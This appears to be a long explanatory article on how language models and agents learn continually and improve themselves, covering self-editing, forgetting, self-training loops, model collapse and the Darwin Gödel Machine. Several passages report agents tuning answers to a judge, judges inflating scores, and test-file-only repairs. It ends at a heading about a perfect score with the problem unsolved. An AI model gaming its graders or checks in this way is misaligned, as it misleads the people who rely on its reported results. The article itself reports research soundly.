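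Training on the passage alone had almost no effect, so restating the facts matters a great deal. SEAL's lead over statements from GPT-4.1, a much larger model, is negligible for single passages but clearer for 200 passages. The outer loop still needs questions with known answers, which people supplied, and it is slow. Each trial update takes 30 to 45 seconds, so two rounds of 50 passages with five lists each would take four to six hours if the updates ran one after another.

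Zweiger and colleagues also report a success rate of 72.5 percent on ARC puzzles. They used 11 puzzles for training and 8 for testing, and they chose only puzzles that the small model could solve with the best test-time training settings. The model chose from a menu of flips, resizings and training settings rather than writing new practice puzzles. With five attempts at each test puzzle, it had 29 successes out of 40. The same model had 8 successes before the outer loop and none from reading the examples alone. Settings chosen by people succeeded every time, but the selection of puzzles more or less guaranteed this. The result shows that a model can learn to choose good training settings, but it provides little evidence about ARC puzzles in general.

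SEAL improves only part of the learning process. The model supplies data and settings, but the rule that turns them into new weights stays fixed, as *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026) points out. The updates also interfered with one another. When researchers gave SEAL one passage after another and kept every update, its scores on earlier passages gradually fell but didn't collapse.

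### Why new lessons damage old ones

Catastrophic forgetting is a sharp drop in performance on earlier tasks after training on later ones. It happens because different tasks use the same weights. For example, a model with two weights, *w*₁ and *w*₂, might compute *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂. Both weights start at 0, and the first task is to output 2 for the input (1, 1). Training raises both weights to 1. The second task is to output 3 for (1, 0). Only *w*₁ affects that output, so training raises it to 3 and leaves *w*₂ at 1. The model now outputs 4 for the first input instead of 2.

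Weights of 3 and −1 would give the right answer to both inputs, so the model could have learned both, but the second round of training didn't measure its performance on the first input. *Revisiting Continual Learning in Language Models* (2026) lists three common remedies. Replay mixes old examples into the new training, which in this case would lead to 3 and −1. Regularization typically penalises changes to weights that mattered before, and distillation trains the updated model to match an older model's outputs. Replay is the most direct, but it requires keeping the old data, and the amount to replay grows as the model learns more.

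In *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026) measured how much a model forgets as it learns facts one at a time. They invented facts (for example, a metal called Zorvathine melts when cooled below −10 °C) and trained a model with 4 billion weights on 20 of them in sequence. They then asked questions that required using the earlier facts, such as whether a Zorvathine vessel would stay solid while holding liquid nitrogen. The model answered 1 percent of these questions correctly when training repeated a single statement of each fact, and 46 percent when training used 24 varied examples per fact.

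A second experiment suggests that the varied examples help because learning from them does less damage to earlier facts, not because they fix each new fact more firmly. The researchers trained a model on one fact and then on ten others, and separately varied how it learned the facts in each stage. When the ten later facts came as repeated statements, the model could answer 8 or 9 percent of the questions about the first fact, however it had learned that fact. When the later facts came with varied examples, it could answer 44 to 48 percent.

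Some forgetting may be a failure to use a fact that has left traces in the weights. Even when the repeatedly drilled model failed every question about a fact, it typically retained 69 percent of the boost that training had given to the fact's probability (measured on a logarithmic scale).

In the two-weight example, the second lesson would do no harm if the two inputs did not overlap. O'Neill and colleagues similarly penalised overlap between successive adapters. The overlap fell by more than half, but scores on the harder questions were 46.7 percent with the penalty and 44.4 percent without it, too small a difference to show an improvement. The overlap was already tiny before the penalty, so it probably wasn't the main cause of the forgetting.

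The pattern is similar with larger lessons. *In-Cell Learning* (2026) wrote four sets of 500 facts into a model, one after another, and the model kept 31 percent of its recall of the first set after learning the other three. The method confines its updates to a limited space, and each update leaves less room for the next. By the paper's estimate, 12 updates would use up 90 percent of the capacity. Neither experiment shows how much the leading models of late 2026 would forget, because developers can replay old data and check for losses before release.

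### Twelve hours of trial and error

These experiments supplied the facts to be learned, whereas an agent at work has to find out for itself what is worth learning. *EdgeBench* (2026), from ByteDance's Seed research group, tests this with 134 long tasks, such as rewriting a compression library or forecasting battery health. Agents work on each task for at least 12 hours. They can run their own tests and submit work to a hidden judge, which returns scores or other feedback. The models' weights stay fixed throughout.

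Claude Opus 4.8 averaged 39.0 points out of 100 after two hours and 51.3 after twelve. A rising best score doesn't prove that an agent is learning, because more attempts also mean more chances to get lucky. The researchers therefore compared two ways of giving Opus 4.8 the same 12 hours on 17 tasks. It reached 43.0 in one continuous run that kept its files and history. The best result from six separate two-hour runs, each starting from nothing, averaged 36.1, so keeping its experience added 6.9 points.

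Most attempts fail even in a successful run. In one task, GPT-5.5 had to reconstruct the published analysis of a gravitational wave from detector data. Only 27 of its 224 submissions (12 percent) raised its best score by at least 0.1 points, but that score rose from 42.8 to 67.0. The biggest jump came in the fifth hour, after feedback on the separate parts of the answer led the agent to concentrate on the motion of the two black holes, which counted most towards the score. These figures come from a single run, so success rates may be quite different for other models and tasks.

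The final scores come from the same judge whose feedback guides the agent, so the best score is only a development score. The gravitational-wave run relied partly on tuning its answer to the judge's feedback and ended with 95 points for one detector's waveform but only 43 and 45 for the two spectrograms. The continuous runs had longer to tune a single answer than the restarted ones, which may explain part of their lead.

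Averaged over all the tasks, the best score after time *t* closely follows an S-shaped curve,

*S*(*t*) = *S*max ÷ (1 + (*t*mid/*t*)^β)

where *S*max is the ceiling, *t*mid is the time taken to reach half of it, and β sets how steep the rise is. *EdgeBench* offers a theory of why learning should take this form, in which each success makes neighbouring ones easier. But several other S-shaped curves fit nearly as well, so the fit is weak evidence for the theory.

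The project also reports that agents' learning speed doubles about every three months, based on how much successive models improved their scores in two hours on 18 tasks. It chose tasks on which the models' first attempts scored about the same, but this doesn't fully separate learning from prior knowledge. A model that knows more about signal processing, for example, can also make better use of the same feedback.

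*EdgeBench* mostly ran the models in two released products, OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code. Agents of this kind can keep information in workspace files, progress notes and a condensed version of the conversation. A larger prompt still helped Opus 4.8, which scored 4.4 points higher after 12 hours when its prompt could hold a million tokens than when it could hold 200,000. Yet a much cruder method, the Ralph loop, starts a new agent at least every two hours with only the existing workspace and a progress file, and it did about as well as a continuous session. On 14 tasks, GPT-5.5 averaged 43.4 with the loop and 42.6 in an ordinary session. The files seem to have preserved most of what the agent needed for the current task, though neither result shows whether it would do better on a *different* task later.

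### Carrying a lesson to the next task

Mittal, Castellani and colleagues (2026) test this in *LatentGym*, a set of simple games played in series. In one game, the agent has to find a hidden number between 1 and 1,000 and learns after each guess whether to go higher or lower. Halving the range each time takes up to ten guesses. But across ten rounds the hidden number is always 592, 781 or 926, so an agent that notices this needs at most three guesses.

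Claude Sonnet 4.6 still started from the middle of the range in round nine, even though its prompt contained the record of every earlier round. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash often did the same. In another series, Gemini was given a hint that there might be a pattern. It wrote that the previous nine numbers had all fallen between 1,461 and 2,278, but then opened with 5,365. Sometimes a full description of the pattern made models do worse, because they applied it too rigidly. Storage can't explain these failures, since the lesson was in the prompt. None of the three was a leading model by late 2026, and stronger ones may do better.

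Training can help a model keep and use what it has learned. Mittal and colleagues used reinforcement learning on Qwen3-8B, an open model, and rewarded it for its total score over a series of ten related rounds. In number guessing, it averaged 5.78 points per series, compared with 3.36 after training on single rounds and 2.23 with no extra training. To find out what had improved, they had one version play the early rounds and another continue from the same record. The model trained on whole series was slightly better at gathering useful information and much better at using it.

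It also beat the untrained model by an average of 14 percent on games left out of its training. That comparison doesn't include a model trained on single rounds, so some of the gain may come from being better at games generally. The training put the habit of checking earlier rounds for a pattern into the weights, while the particular numbers stayed in the prompt.

Notes can preserve such details after the conversation ends. Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Recursa* on an invented law firm with 9,288 files. The files total about 108 million tokens, far too many for any of these prompts. Copies of one model read through the files and wrote 14 skills, including a guide to where things are. They then attempted 150 training tasks, studied their failures and revised the skills. They kept a revision only if it fixed failures without causing new ones.

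The agent was then tested on 100 further tasks, and an answer passed only if it met every requirement. With the model DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, the pass rate rose from 30 to 55 percent, and with Qwen3.8-Flash from 35 to 46 percent. Reading the files in advance made little difference to accuracy, though it cut the text the agent had to process by a fifth to a quarter. Most of the improvement came from practice. For example, one task was to find the latest signed merger agreement with a "no-shop" clause, which stops a seller from courting other buyers. Before practice, the agent accepted only clauses with that heading. Afterwards it also searched for "Exclusivity" and "No Solicitation", and found the right agreement.

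The 55 percent may somewhat overstate the improvement. It comes from DeepSeek's second version of the notes. The first version scored higher on the training tasks but only 48 percent on the test, so anyone choosing by training score would have picked the weaker version. A model also did the grading. Even so, 48 percent would be a large gain over 30 without any change to the weights. Zhu and colleagues call the process recursive self-improvement because the notes also guide the model when it revises them. The model and the scaffold stay fixed, and improving them is future work.

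### Whether notes are enough

O'Neill and colleagues call continual learning a long-standing gap between language models and people. On this view, an agent that relies on notes is like an employee who has to reread their file every morning. It can keep only what can be written down, and it has to recognise when a note applies. In the Brainfuck experiment, for example, written advice did not help Claude Sonnet 4.6, while a library of working code helped it greatly. *LatentGym* also shows that models can fail to act on a lesson even when it is available to them.

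Others think long prompts and good notes will make weight updates unnecessary. People can read notes, check them against their sources and delete the bad ones. They can also give the notes to a different model, as happened with the Brainfuck library, whereas an adapter generally works only with the model it was made for. Proponents of this view also argue that a failure to apply notes is a weakness in reasoning, and that reasoning is improving quickly.

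For isolated facts, the evidence currently favours notes over training the weights. O'Neill and colleagues' small model answered 91 percent of questions acceptably with the relevant fact in the prompt, compared with 46 percent for facts trained into the weights, though the 91 percent was scored by a looser standard. The evidence on skills that take long practice is much thinner. *Recursa* shows that notes can hold some professional judgement, but it doesn't test training the weights on the same experience.

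A fair test would give two copies of a model the same few months of work and the same computing budget. One would keep notes and the other would update its weights, and both would then be tested on new tasks and on their old abilities. If the copy with notes stopped improving while the other kept improving and retained its old abilities, the missing ability would be making lasting changes to the weights. If the copy with notes kept pace even after its notes had grown to hundreds of times the length of its prompt, there would be little reason to update the weights and risk forgetting.

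## Training on the model's own answers

SEAL trained a model on statements the model had written, but the facts in them came from passages that people supplied. Other methods train a model on its own answers to problems, with no passage supplied. This can seem at first unlikely to help, because if the model can't solve a problem, its answers don't contain the solution, and training on them should only reinforce its mistakes.

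Training a model on its own answers can help because those answers vary. The model chooses each token partly at random, so it may solve a problem on one attempt and fail on the next. If there is a way to tell the good attempts from the bad, the model can train on only the good ones. This works best when checking an answer is easier than producing it. For example, a sudoku can take an hour to solve but only a minute or two to check.

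### The gap between producing and checking

Researchers call this difference the generation-verification gap. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) defines it for a check that chooses one of *n* answers from the same model:

gap = (accuracy of the chosen answer) − (accuracy of a single answer)

*Mind the Gap* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) uses a more general definition that also covers cases where one model produces the answers and another checks them.

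If a model solves a certain kind of problem 30 percent of the time, the chance that *n* independent tries all fail is 0.7ⁿ. A perfect check would find a correct answer whenever at least one try succeeds.

| Tries | Chance that at least one is right |
|---|---|
| 1 | 30% |
| 2 | 51% |
| 4 | 76% |
| 8 | 94% |

With eight tries, the gap is 64 percentage points. Training on the chosen answers makes them more probable, so the model becomes more likely to give a right answer on its first try. The new information comes from the check, which separates right answers from wrong ones. But the check can only choose among answers the model produces. If the model solved such problems once in 10,000 tries, eight tries would succeed on fewer than one problem in a thousand.

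An imperfect check can still improve the training examples. Suppose 30 out of 100 answers are right, and the check accepts 90 percent of the right answers and 20 percent of the wrong ones. It then accepts 27 right answers and 14 wrong ones, which raises the share of right answers from 30 percent to 66 percent. If the check accepted right and wrong answers at the same rate, the share would stay at 30 percent.

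A model can also check its own answers, most simply by taking a majority vote among them. If it gives the right answer 40 percent of the time and spreads the rest over many wrong ones, the vote will usually pick the right answer. But if it gives the right answer 30 percent of the time and one particular wrong answer 45 percent of the time, the vote will usually pick the wrong one, and training on that answer will make the mistake more common.

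The gap also depends on the subject. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) reports a gap even in creative writing, which has no answer key. Two small models could pick out responses that were better than those they produced on a single try, and the larger of the two gained more from choosing. For isolated facts there may be no gap, because a model that has never encountered a date can't check it either.

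### Correction with and without an outside check

The most direct way to use the gap is to ask a model to review its answer and fix any mistakes. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) tried this in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* and found that the review often made the model's reasoning worse. GPT-4's accuracy on school mathematics problems fell from 95.5 to 91.5 percent after one review. Some earlier studies had reported gains, but they relied on an outside check, using the answer key to stop the revisions once the answer was right.

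Developers have since mostly stopped relying on models to review their own answers unaided. Chen, Wang and Qu find that almost every new system in their survey bases its criticism on something external, such as running the code or looking up a source. They add that unaided review still has some value when the model rechecks explicit constraints, such as a word limit.

Second, developers now train models to reason at length before answering, and these models often recheck their work and backtrack. Some have a "thinking" setting that can be switched off for quicker answers. *Recursive Self-Improvement via On-Policy Distillation for Reasoning* (Yin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model Qwen3-8B averages 19.5 percent on competition mathematics with thinking off and 62.1 percent with it on. Not all of that difference comes from catching mistakes, but unaided reasoning is clearly no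 longer as weak as it was in 2023. Developers can also train checking separately. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) reports that training a model to check answers also makes it better at producing them, but training it to produce answers does not make it better at checking them.

An outside check can still make a large difference. In *Compiler-Guided Inference-Time Adaptation*, Li and Krishnamachari (2026) tested GPT-5 on 56 exercises in Idris, a rare programming language with about 2,300 projects on GitHub. They then tried several kinds of help on the exercises GPT-5 had failed.

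| Help given | Exercises solved, of 56 |
|---|---|
| None | 22 |
| Failed tests reported by the exercise website, one round or five | 27 |
| A manual of common errors, written by GPT-5 | 30 |
| An Idris reference manual | 34 |
| Compiler errors and failed local tests, up to 20 rounds | 54 |

A compiler translates a program into a form that the computer can run. If the program breaks the language's rules, the compiler rejects it with a specific error message. Most of GPT-5's mistakes broke these rules, for example by using names it had never defined. The error messages helped it raise its success rate from 39 to 96 percent.

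Part of the improvement may come from the 20 extra tries. If each of the 34 failed exercises had a 10 percent chance of success on any plain retry, 20 retries would solve about 30 of them, almost as many as the 32 the compiler loop solved. Li and Krishnamachari did not test plain retries. However, five rounds of feedback from the website solved no more exercises than one round, so extra tries alone probably did little.

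The University of Southern California, where the two work, announced the result in March 2026 in an article titled "The AI That Taught Itself" (Gruet, 2026). But GPT-5's weights never changed, and Gruet acknowledges that the system keeps nothing from one problem to the next. GPT-5 corrected 32 programs, but there is no evidence that this made it better at writing new ones. One way to make such gains last is to train the model on the corrected programs.

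### Turning good answers into training data

Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) did this for reasoning in *STaR*, short for Self-Taught Reasoner. Their loop has four steps.

1. The model writes out its reasoning and an answer for each problem in a large set.
2. A program compares the answers with the key and keeps the reasoning that led to right ones.
3. For each problem that the model got wrong, it receives the right answer as a hint and tries to write reasoning that leads there.
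4. The researchers fine-tune the original model on all the reasoning they kept, then use the new model to start again.

A model with 6 billion weights scored 72.5 percent on multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge after training on its own reasoning, compared with 60 percent after training on the answers alone. The loop needs an answer key, and the key contains only the final answers, so it can't be used to check the reasoning directly. With five choices, a guess is right a fifth of the time, so the loop keeps some bad reasoning.

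When a task has no answer key, a model can be trained on its own scoring of its answers. In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) had a model write new requests, answer each one several times and score its answers out of five. They then trained it to prefer its high-scoring answers to its low-scoring ones. After three rounds of training, GPT-4 preferred the model's answers to those of a strong competing model 20 percent of the time, up from 10 percent after the first round. But the answers also became more than twice as long, and model judges tend to favor long answers, so it is hard to say how much better they were. The model's scoring also moved closer to human judgments.

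### Models that set their own problems

A fixed set of problems eventually becomes too easy for a model that keeps improving. In self-play, the model competes against itself, so its opponent improves as it does. This has worked very well in games. AlphaGo Zero, a Go program that DeepMind described in 2017, started from random moves and within days won 100 games to none against the version that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. It didn't need to learn from human games because the rules of Go determine who has won.

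Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) looked for something similar in *Absolute Zero* and chose programming. One model writes a short program with an input, then tries to solve puzzles based on it, such as predicting the output, finding an input that gives a certain output, or reconstructing the program from examples. Running the program settles the answer. If the model solves a puzzle on a share *p* of its attempts, it earns the following for having set it:

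reward = 1 − *p* if *p* is above 0, and 0 otherwise

In "Absolute Zero: Reinforced Self-play Reasoning with Zero Data", a model writes its own coding puzzles and trains on solving them. It gets no reward for writing puzzles that it always or never solves, and the most for hard ones that it can still solve. A coding model with 7 billion weights raised its average score on outside tests of coding and mathematics from 40.2 to 50.4 percent, though it had set itself no mathematics problems. "Zero" means that people supplied none of the problems, but the model had already trained on a huge amount of text and code written by people.

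*R-Zero* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) trains a model without even running code to check its answers. One copy of the model writes mathematics problems and is rewarded most when another copy's answers split about evenly. The second copy is then trained with its own majority answer as the key. Over three rounds, it improved on outside tests, but the share of majority answers that a stronger model judged correct fell from 79 percent in the first round to 63 percent in the third. As training advances, the problems get harder and the answers more divided, which makes the majority answer a less reliable key.

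| Loop | Source of the problems | What decides which answers to reinforce |
|---|---|---|
| STaR | People | An answer key |
| Self-rewarding models | Mostly the model | The model's own scores |
| Absolute Zero | The model | Running the code |
| R-Zero | A copy of the model | A majority vote |

### From 21 to 66 percent in 30 steps

Yin and colleagues achieved some of the largest gains in a study from September 2026. All the loops above judge whole answers, which gives little indication of where an answer went wrong. Their method instead trains on every token, using two copies of the same model. One copy, the student, attempts a problem. The other, the teacher, has the verified solution in its prompt. At each point in the student's attempt, the teacher computes how probable each possible next token is, and training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's. After each step, the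 teacher takes on the student's new weights. The model also trains on shorter rewrites of its own attempts, provided that they reach the right answer.

The test has 120 problems from four mathematics competitions, with 12 attempts at each. The results for a model with 14 billion weights were as follows.

| Training step | Average accuracy | Average length of answer, in tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 21.4% | 3,548 |
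| 10 | 25.9% | 4,585 |
| 20 | 42.6% | 7,463 |
| 30 | 66.4% | 15,877 |
| 50 | 65.2% | 20,050 |

Updating the teacher evidently helps. When Yin and colleagues left out the rewrites and kept the teacher frozen, an 8-billion-weight model reached 48.0 percent, compared with 65.8 percent when the teacher changed along with the student.

The 14-billion-weight model's score tripled in 30 steps, but all these scores are with thinking off. The 8-billion-weight model rose from 19.5 to 66.0 percent with thinking off, while the untrained model scored 62.1 percent with thinking on, using answers of about the same length. The smallest model, with 1.7 billion weights, reached 26.9 percent after training, well below the 36.9 percent it could already achieve by thinking. So the training mostly taught the models to reason at length in a mode where they hadn't been doing so. Beyond that, it added about 4 points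 for the 8-billion-weight model, and part of this gain may be luck, since the reported figure is the best of several checkpoints on the test itself.

The larger model had stopped improving, though its drop from 66.4 to 65.2 percent is too small to show that it was getting worse. The 8-billion-weight model also stayed at around 65 percent from step 100 to step 200, so there is no sign here that improvement kept leading to further improvement.

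### When the judge accepts more and more wrong answers

A training loop that relies on a model judge can also raise its score without improving its answers. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) had a small model answer school mathematics problems, judge its own answers without an answer key, and train to produce more answers like those it accepted. The model had to answer without written reasoning, which kept its accuracy low. The share of answers the judge accepted rose from 72 to 94 percent, while accuracy, measured against a hidden answer key, stayed at about 20 percent.

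Before training, about 28 percent of the accepted answers were right, and afterwards about 21 percent. When Zhou rewarded matches with the answer key instead, accuracy rose by 3 points and the inflation disappeared, so the judge was the cause. A tougher panel didn't solve the problem either. Judges from three model families, voting unanimously, still accepted 55 percent of the wrong answers. (Chen, Zhu and Zheng prove more generally that errors shared between judges inflate measured gains.)

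This is close to a worst case. A judge can overrate only wrong answers, so its pass rate can exceed the true accuracy by at most the share of answers that are wrong. When the models could write out their reasoning, they were right 76 to 88 percent of the time, and the difference was only 9 to 13 percentage points.

Zhou also found a remedy, which was to make the judge commit to its own answer before using the proposed one. The judge then accepted only 1.2 percent of wrong answers. Just telling it to recompute the answer had little effect, and it still accepted 72 percent. The remedy works because the judge, which was allowed to reason, could solve about 93 percent of these problems itself. But checking an answer this way is no easier than producing one, so the loop is useful only for teaching the model to give quickly an answer that it could already work out slowly.

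### Gains that shrink and gains that vanish

Better checks don't guarantee lasting gains. In *ECG-RSI*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a model to read electrocardiograms, which record the heart's electrical activity. In each round, their system looked at the model's errors, generated new questions about its weak points, and tried three sets of 10,000 questions. It kept the version of the model that did best on a separate selection set. The system checked generated recordings by measuring them again to confirm that the intended changes were there.

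| Round | Error rate on the feedback questions | Average score on seven outside tests | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 39.6% | 30.15 | |
| 1 | 32.8% | 43.22 | 13.07 |
| 2 | 26.8% | 46.23 | 3.01 |
| 3 | 21.3% | 46.61 | 0.38 |

The total gain was large and took the model slightly past GPT-5.6 Sol, which scored 44.50. But the outside gains nearly stopped in the third and last round, when four of the seven outside scores fell. The feedback questions alone would not have revealed this slowdown, because errors on them kept falling at almost the same pace. The questions may have contributed to it, since two physicians who reviewed 240 of them gave the answers an average of only 0.88 out of 1 for accuracy.

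Chen, Zhu and Zheng found similar results in 24 of the 114 studies they examined. In those studies, gains made during development carried over to outside tests only partly or not at all. 24 out of 114 isn't a failure rate, because most of the studies don't report both development and outside test scores in a way that would show such a difference.

Repeatedly training a model on its own answers can even destroy the ability the training is meant to improve. Lin (2026), in *Self-Improvement Can Self-Regress*, trained a model with 7 billion weights on programming problems, using reinforcement learning with a program that ran the model's code and marked it right or wrong. The model's success rate rose from 25 to 81 percent in the first 50 steps, then fell almost to zero by step 200. That was one run, but models with 3 and 7 billion weights showed the same rise and fall in shorter runs from several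 random starting points.

In this case, the success rate on real code collapsed, so the problem wasn't a judge overrating the answers. According to Lin, training first strengthens useful habits the model already has, then narrows it to a few patterns that happened to earn rewards, until it loses the variety it needs to solve other problems. Penalties for moving too far from the starting model didn't prevent the collapse.

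Stopping early helped. When Lin restarted training from the model saved at step 50, it was still at 81 percent 20 steps later, while the model from step 150 ended at zero. A more stable training method improved the final results but left a similar drop within each run. Collapse isn't inevitable, however, since Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025), in *ProRL*, trained a 1.5-billion-weight model for more than 2,000 steps and it kept improving. They used many kinds of problems and periodically reset the reference point that limits how far training can move the model.

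### Model collapse

A different kind of collapse can occur when each new model trains on the previous one's unchecked output. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) showed this in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*. They fine-tuned a small language model on encyclopedia text, had it generate text to train the next model, and repeated the process. Later models produced more and more repetitive nonsense.

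When each generation of a model trains on the previous generation's answers, rare facts disappear first. If a fact appears in one sentence in a thousand, a sample of a thousand sentences will miss it 37 percent of the time. A model trained only on that sample cannot recover the fact, and each generation loses a few more.

The main reply is that nobody has to throw away the original data. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) compared replacing the data in each generation with adding to it. For linear regression, they could calculate the result exactly. If *E* is the first model's error, the error after *n* generations is

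replacing: *n* × *E*

adding: (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/*n*²) × *E*

After ten generations, the error is 10 times as large if each new batch of data replaces the old data, but only 1.55 times as large if the data accumulates. With accumulation, it never exceeds 1.65 times. The *n*th batch makes up only one *n*th of the accumulated data, so each new batch's errors matter less. Gerstgrasser and colleagues found the same contrast in experiments with language models.

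Others think this reply is too optimistic. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) cites a result by Dohmatob and colleagues that even a tiny share of generated data can stop a model from benefiting from a larger training set. The two results are compatible, since a model's error can stay within a limit without falling as data is added. Keeping the original data therefore prevents the error from growing without limit, though it may not make generated data useful.

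Neither result applies directly to a loop such as STaR, because checking answers and discarding the wrong ones adds information in every round that plain copying does not. The loss of variety still carries over, because a check that rewards only right answers does nothing to preserve unusual ones.

### New abilities or more reliable ones

A model that solves more problems after such training may have learned to do something new, or it may just succeed more often at what it could sometimes do before. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* They compared models before and after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, and counted a problem as solved if any of *k* tries succeeded. The trained models did better with one try, but the original models caught up and often overtook them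 when given many. On one set of coding problems, training raised the score from 23.8 to 28.1 percent with a single try. With 128 tries, the original model solved about half the problems and the trained one 42.8 percent.

An invented example with two problems shows how this can happen.

| | Chance of solving A in one try | Chance of solving B in one try | Average with 1 try | Average with 256 tries |
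|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 40% | 1% | 20.5% | 96% |
| After training | 90% | 0% | 45% | 50% |

Training made the model much more reliable on A but removed its small chance of solving B. Yue and colleagues concluded that current methods mostly make existing abilities more reliable and can narrow the range of problems a model is able to solve. They found that training on a stronger model's reasoning could widen that range, as one would expect if new abilities have to come from outside the model. Yin and colleagues' results with thinking switched on and off fit this view well, as does Lin's account of the early gains.

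One objection is that allowing many tries rewards guessing. Answers in the American competition AIME are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 256 random guesses, with repeats allowed, would include the right one 23 percent of the time. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, counted a try only if its reasoning was also right. On such competition problems, the trained model stayed ahead of the base model even with many tries. However, they used a model to judge the reasoning. Guessing also can't explain the coding results, because a random program practically never passes its tests.

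Another objection is that the training Yue and colleagues studied was too short and too narrow. In *ProRL*, the trained model solved some kinds of puzzle that the original never solved, however many tries it had. The gains were largest where the original was weakest. On some mathematics problems that the original already handled well, the trained model was again more reliable but did not solve a wider range of problems.

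*From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* (Yuan, Chen and colleagues, 2025) provides the clearest evidence for a new ability. The researchers invented text operations with meaningless names and taught a model each one separately. After reinforcement learning on problems that combined two operations, the model could combine more than two, which it could hardly do before. Training on single operations did not have this effect, and neither did fine-tuning on correct solutions to the combined problems. Since the operations were invented, the model can't have learned their combinations in pretraining. Assembling a rule from old parts counts as task learning, so reinforcement learning did add an ability here, though a modest one.

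AlphaGo Zero had already shown that reinforcement learning can build strong skill from scratch, so the dispute is about language models and the methods currently used to train them. Evidence from 2025 suggests that most of the gain in typical training came from better reliability, and that new abilities appeared when the training was long and varied or required new combinations of skills. The distinction between reliability and new ability matters less when the original chance of success is tiny. A model that needs a million tries to find a proof can't prove the theorem in any useful sense, so training that makes the proof likely gives the model a new ability in practice.

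A self-training loop that only makes existing abilities more reliable eventually stops improving the model, because its gains depend on the gap between the model's first try and the best of its many tries. Once that gap closes, the check can no longer select an answer better than the first. To keep improving, the model needs harder problems that it can still occasionally solve, and a check that remains accurate on them.

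## Agents that rewrite their own code

Training a model on its own answers changes its weights but usually not the program around it, called the scaffold. Other systems keep the weights fixed and let the agent edit its scaffold, which can include its instructions, tools or memory. The scaffold is text, so an agent that can repair a bug in someone else's program can also edit its own. Before the agent starts, people usually choose the underlying model, the benchmark that scores each new version, and the rule for which versions to keep.

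### One round of the Darwin Gödel Machine

Schmidhuber's Gödel machine rewrites itself only when it can prove that the change will help. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) replaces the proof with a test. Its system starts with one simple coding agent that can run commands and view or overwrite whole files. It then repeats the following steps until it has produced 80 new agents.

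1. The system picks a parent from an archive, which holds every working agent so far. It picks at random but favours agents with high scores and few children.
2. A separate model, OpenAI's o1, reads the log of a task that the parent failed and proposes one general improvement.
3. The parent carries out the proposal on a copy of its own code. The result is a child.
4. The child attempts 10 benchmark tasks. If it passes this stage it attempts 50 more, and on one of the two benchmarks the strongest agents go on to 200 in all.
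5. The child joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scored worse than its parent. Otherwise the system discards it.

In the first step, an agent's chance of becoming a parent is proportional to

1/(1 + *e*^(−10(*a* − 0.5))) × 1/(1 + *n*)

where *a* is the share of tasks it solves and *n* is the number of working children it already has. An agent that solves half its tasks has a weight of 0.5 with no children and 0.1 with four. One that solves only 20 percent and has no children has a weight of 0.05, so the system still tries it now and then. This matters because a useful change can lower the score at first. The best agent's line of descent included two versions that scored below their parents.

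The agents' edits to their own code were ordinary engineering. One let the agent replace a single passage in a file instead of overwriting the whole file. Another made the agent try again if its proposed repair changed nothing besides test files. Later agents made several attempts at a task and had a model choose the best.

### How much the changing improver contributed

Zhang, Hu and colleagues ran the system separately on SWE-bench, a collection of bugs from real software projects, and on Polyglot, a set of exercises in six programming languages. They also ran three reduced versions of the system.

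| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot, 50 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Original agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| The original agent makes every edit | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| Only the best agent so far becomes a parent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| The archive keeps only the latest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

The full system solved 50 percent of the SWE-bench tasks, about the same as the 51 percent solved by a leading open-source agent that people had built.

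In the third row the improver is frozen, meaning the original agent does all the editing however good its descendants become. This version still gained 19 points on SWE-bench, so most of the full system's 30-point gain didn't require a changing improver. Letting the improver change added another 11 points, but some of that lead may come from extra spending. A full run on SWE-bench took about two weeks and cost about $22,000, compared with about $10,000 for the frozen version. There is some direct evidence that the later agents were better editors, since about 51 percent of the children in the full system could still edit code, compared with 32.5 percent when the original agent made every edit.

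Luck probably doesn't explain the Polyglot result, since three runs of the full system averaged 40.7 percent with a standard deviation of 2.3 points. Zhang, Hu and colleagues report no repeated runs for SWE-bench.

### What the "self" is

The agent as a whole, model and scaffold together, has clearly improved, but the model would do no better than before if returned to the original scaffold. Whether this counts as self-improvement therefore depends on whether the self includes the scaffold. The improved scaffold can also be used with another model. When Zhang, Hu and colleagues put Claude 3.7 Sonnet into the scaffold that had evolved with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, its SWE-bench score rose from 19 to 59.5 percent.

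The scaffold that evolved on Polyglot transferred much less well to other models. It was evolved with OpenAI's o3-mini, and it raised the scores of the two Claude models by only 1.3 and 1.2 points, or about three tasks each. Zhang, Hu and colleagues count this as generalising across models, but a difference this small could easily be due to chance. They also acknowledge that stronger models now manage current coding benchmarks with simpler scaffolds, so a scaffold that makes up for one model's weaknesses may do little for the next one.

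A few systems change the model as well. In *RSI-Env*, Qu, Fan and colleagues (2026) let an agent train its own weights and edit its scaffold, and each accepted version runs the next round. The system started from Qwen3.8-27B and received no feedback from the benchmarks. Its score rose from 65.2 to 73.2 percent on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, and from 53.3 to 56.7 percent on the mathematics competition AIME, a gain of one problem if the test has the usual 30. Qu and colleagues found it hard to preserve gains in one ability while improving another.

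### A perfect score with the problem unsolved

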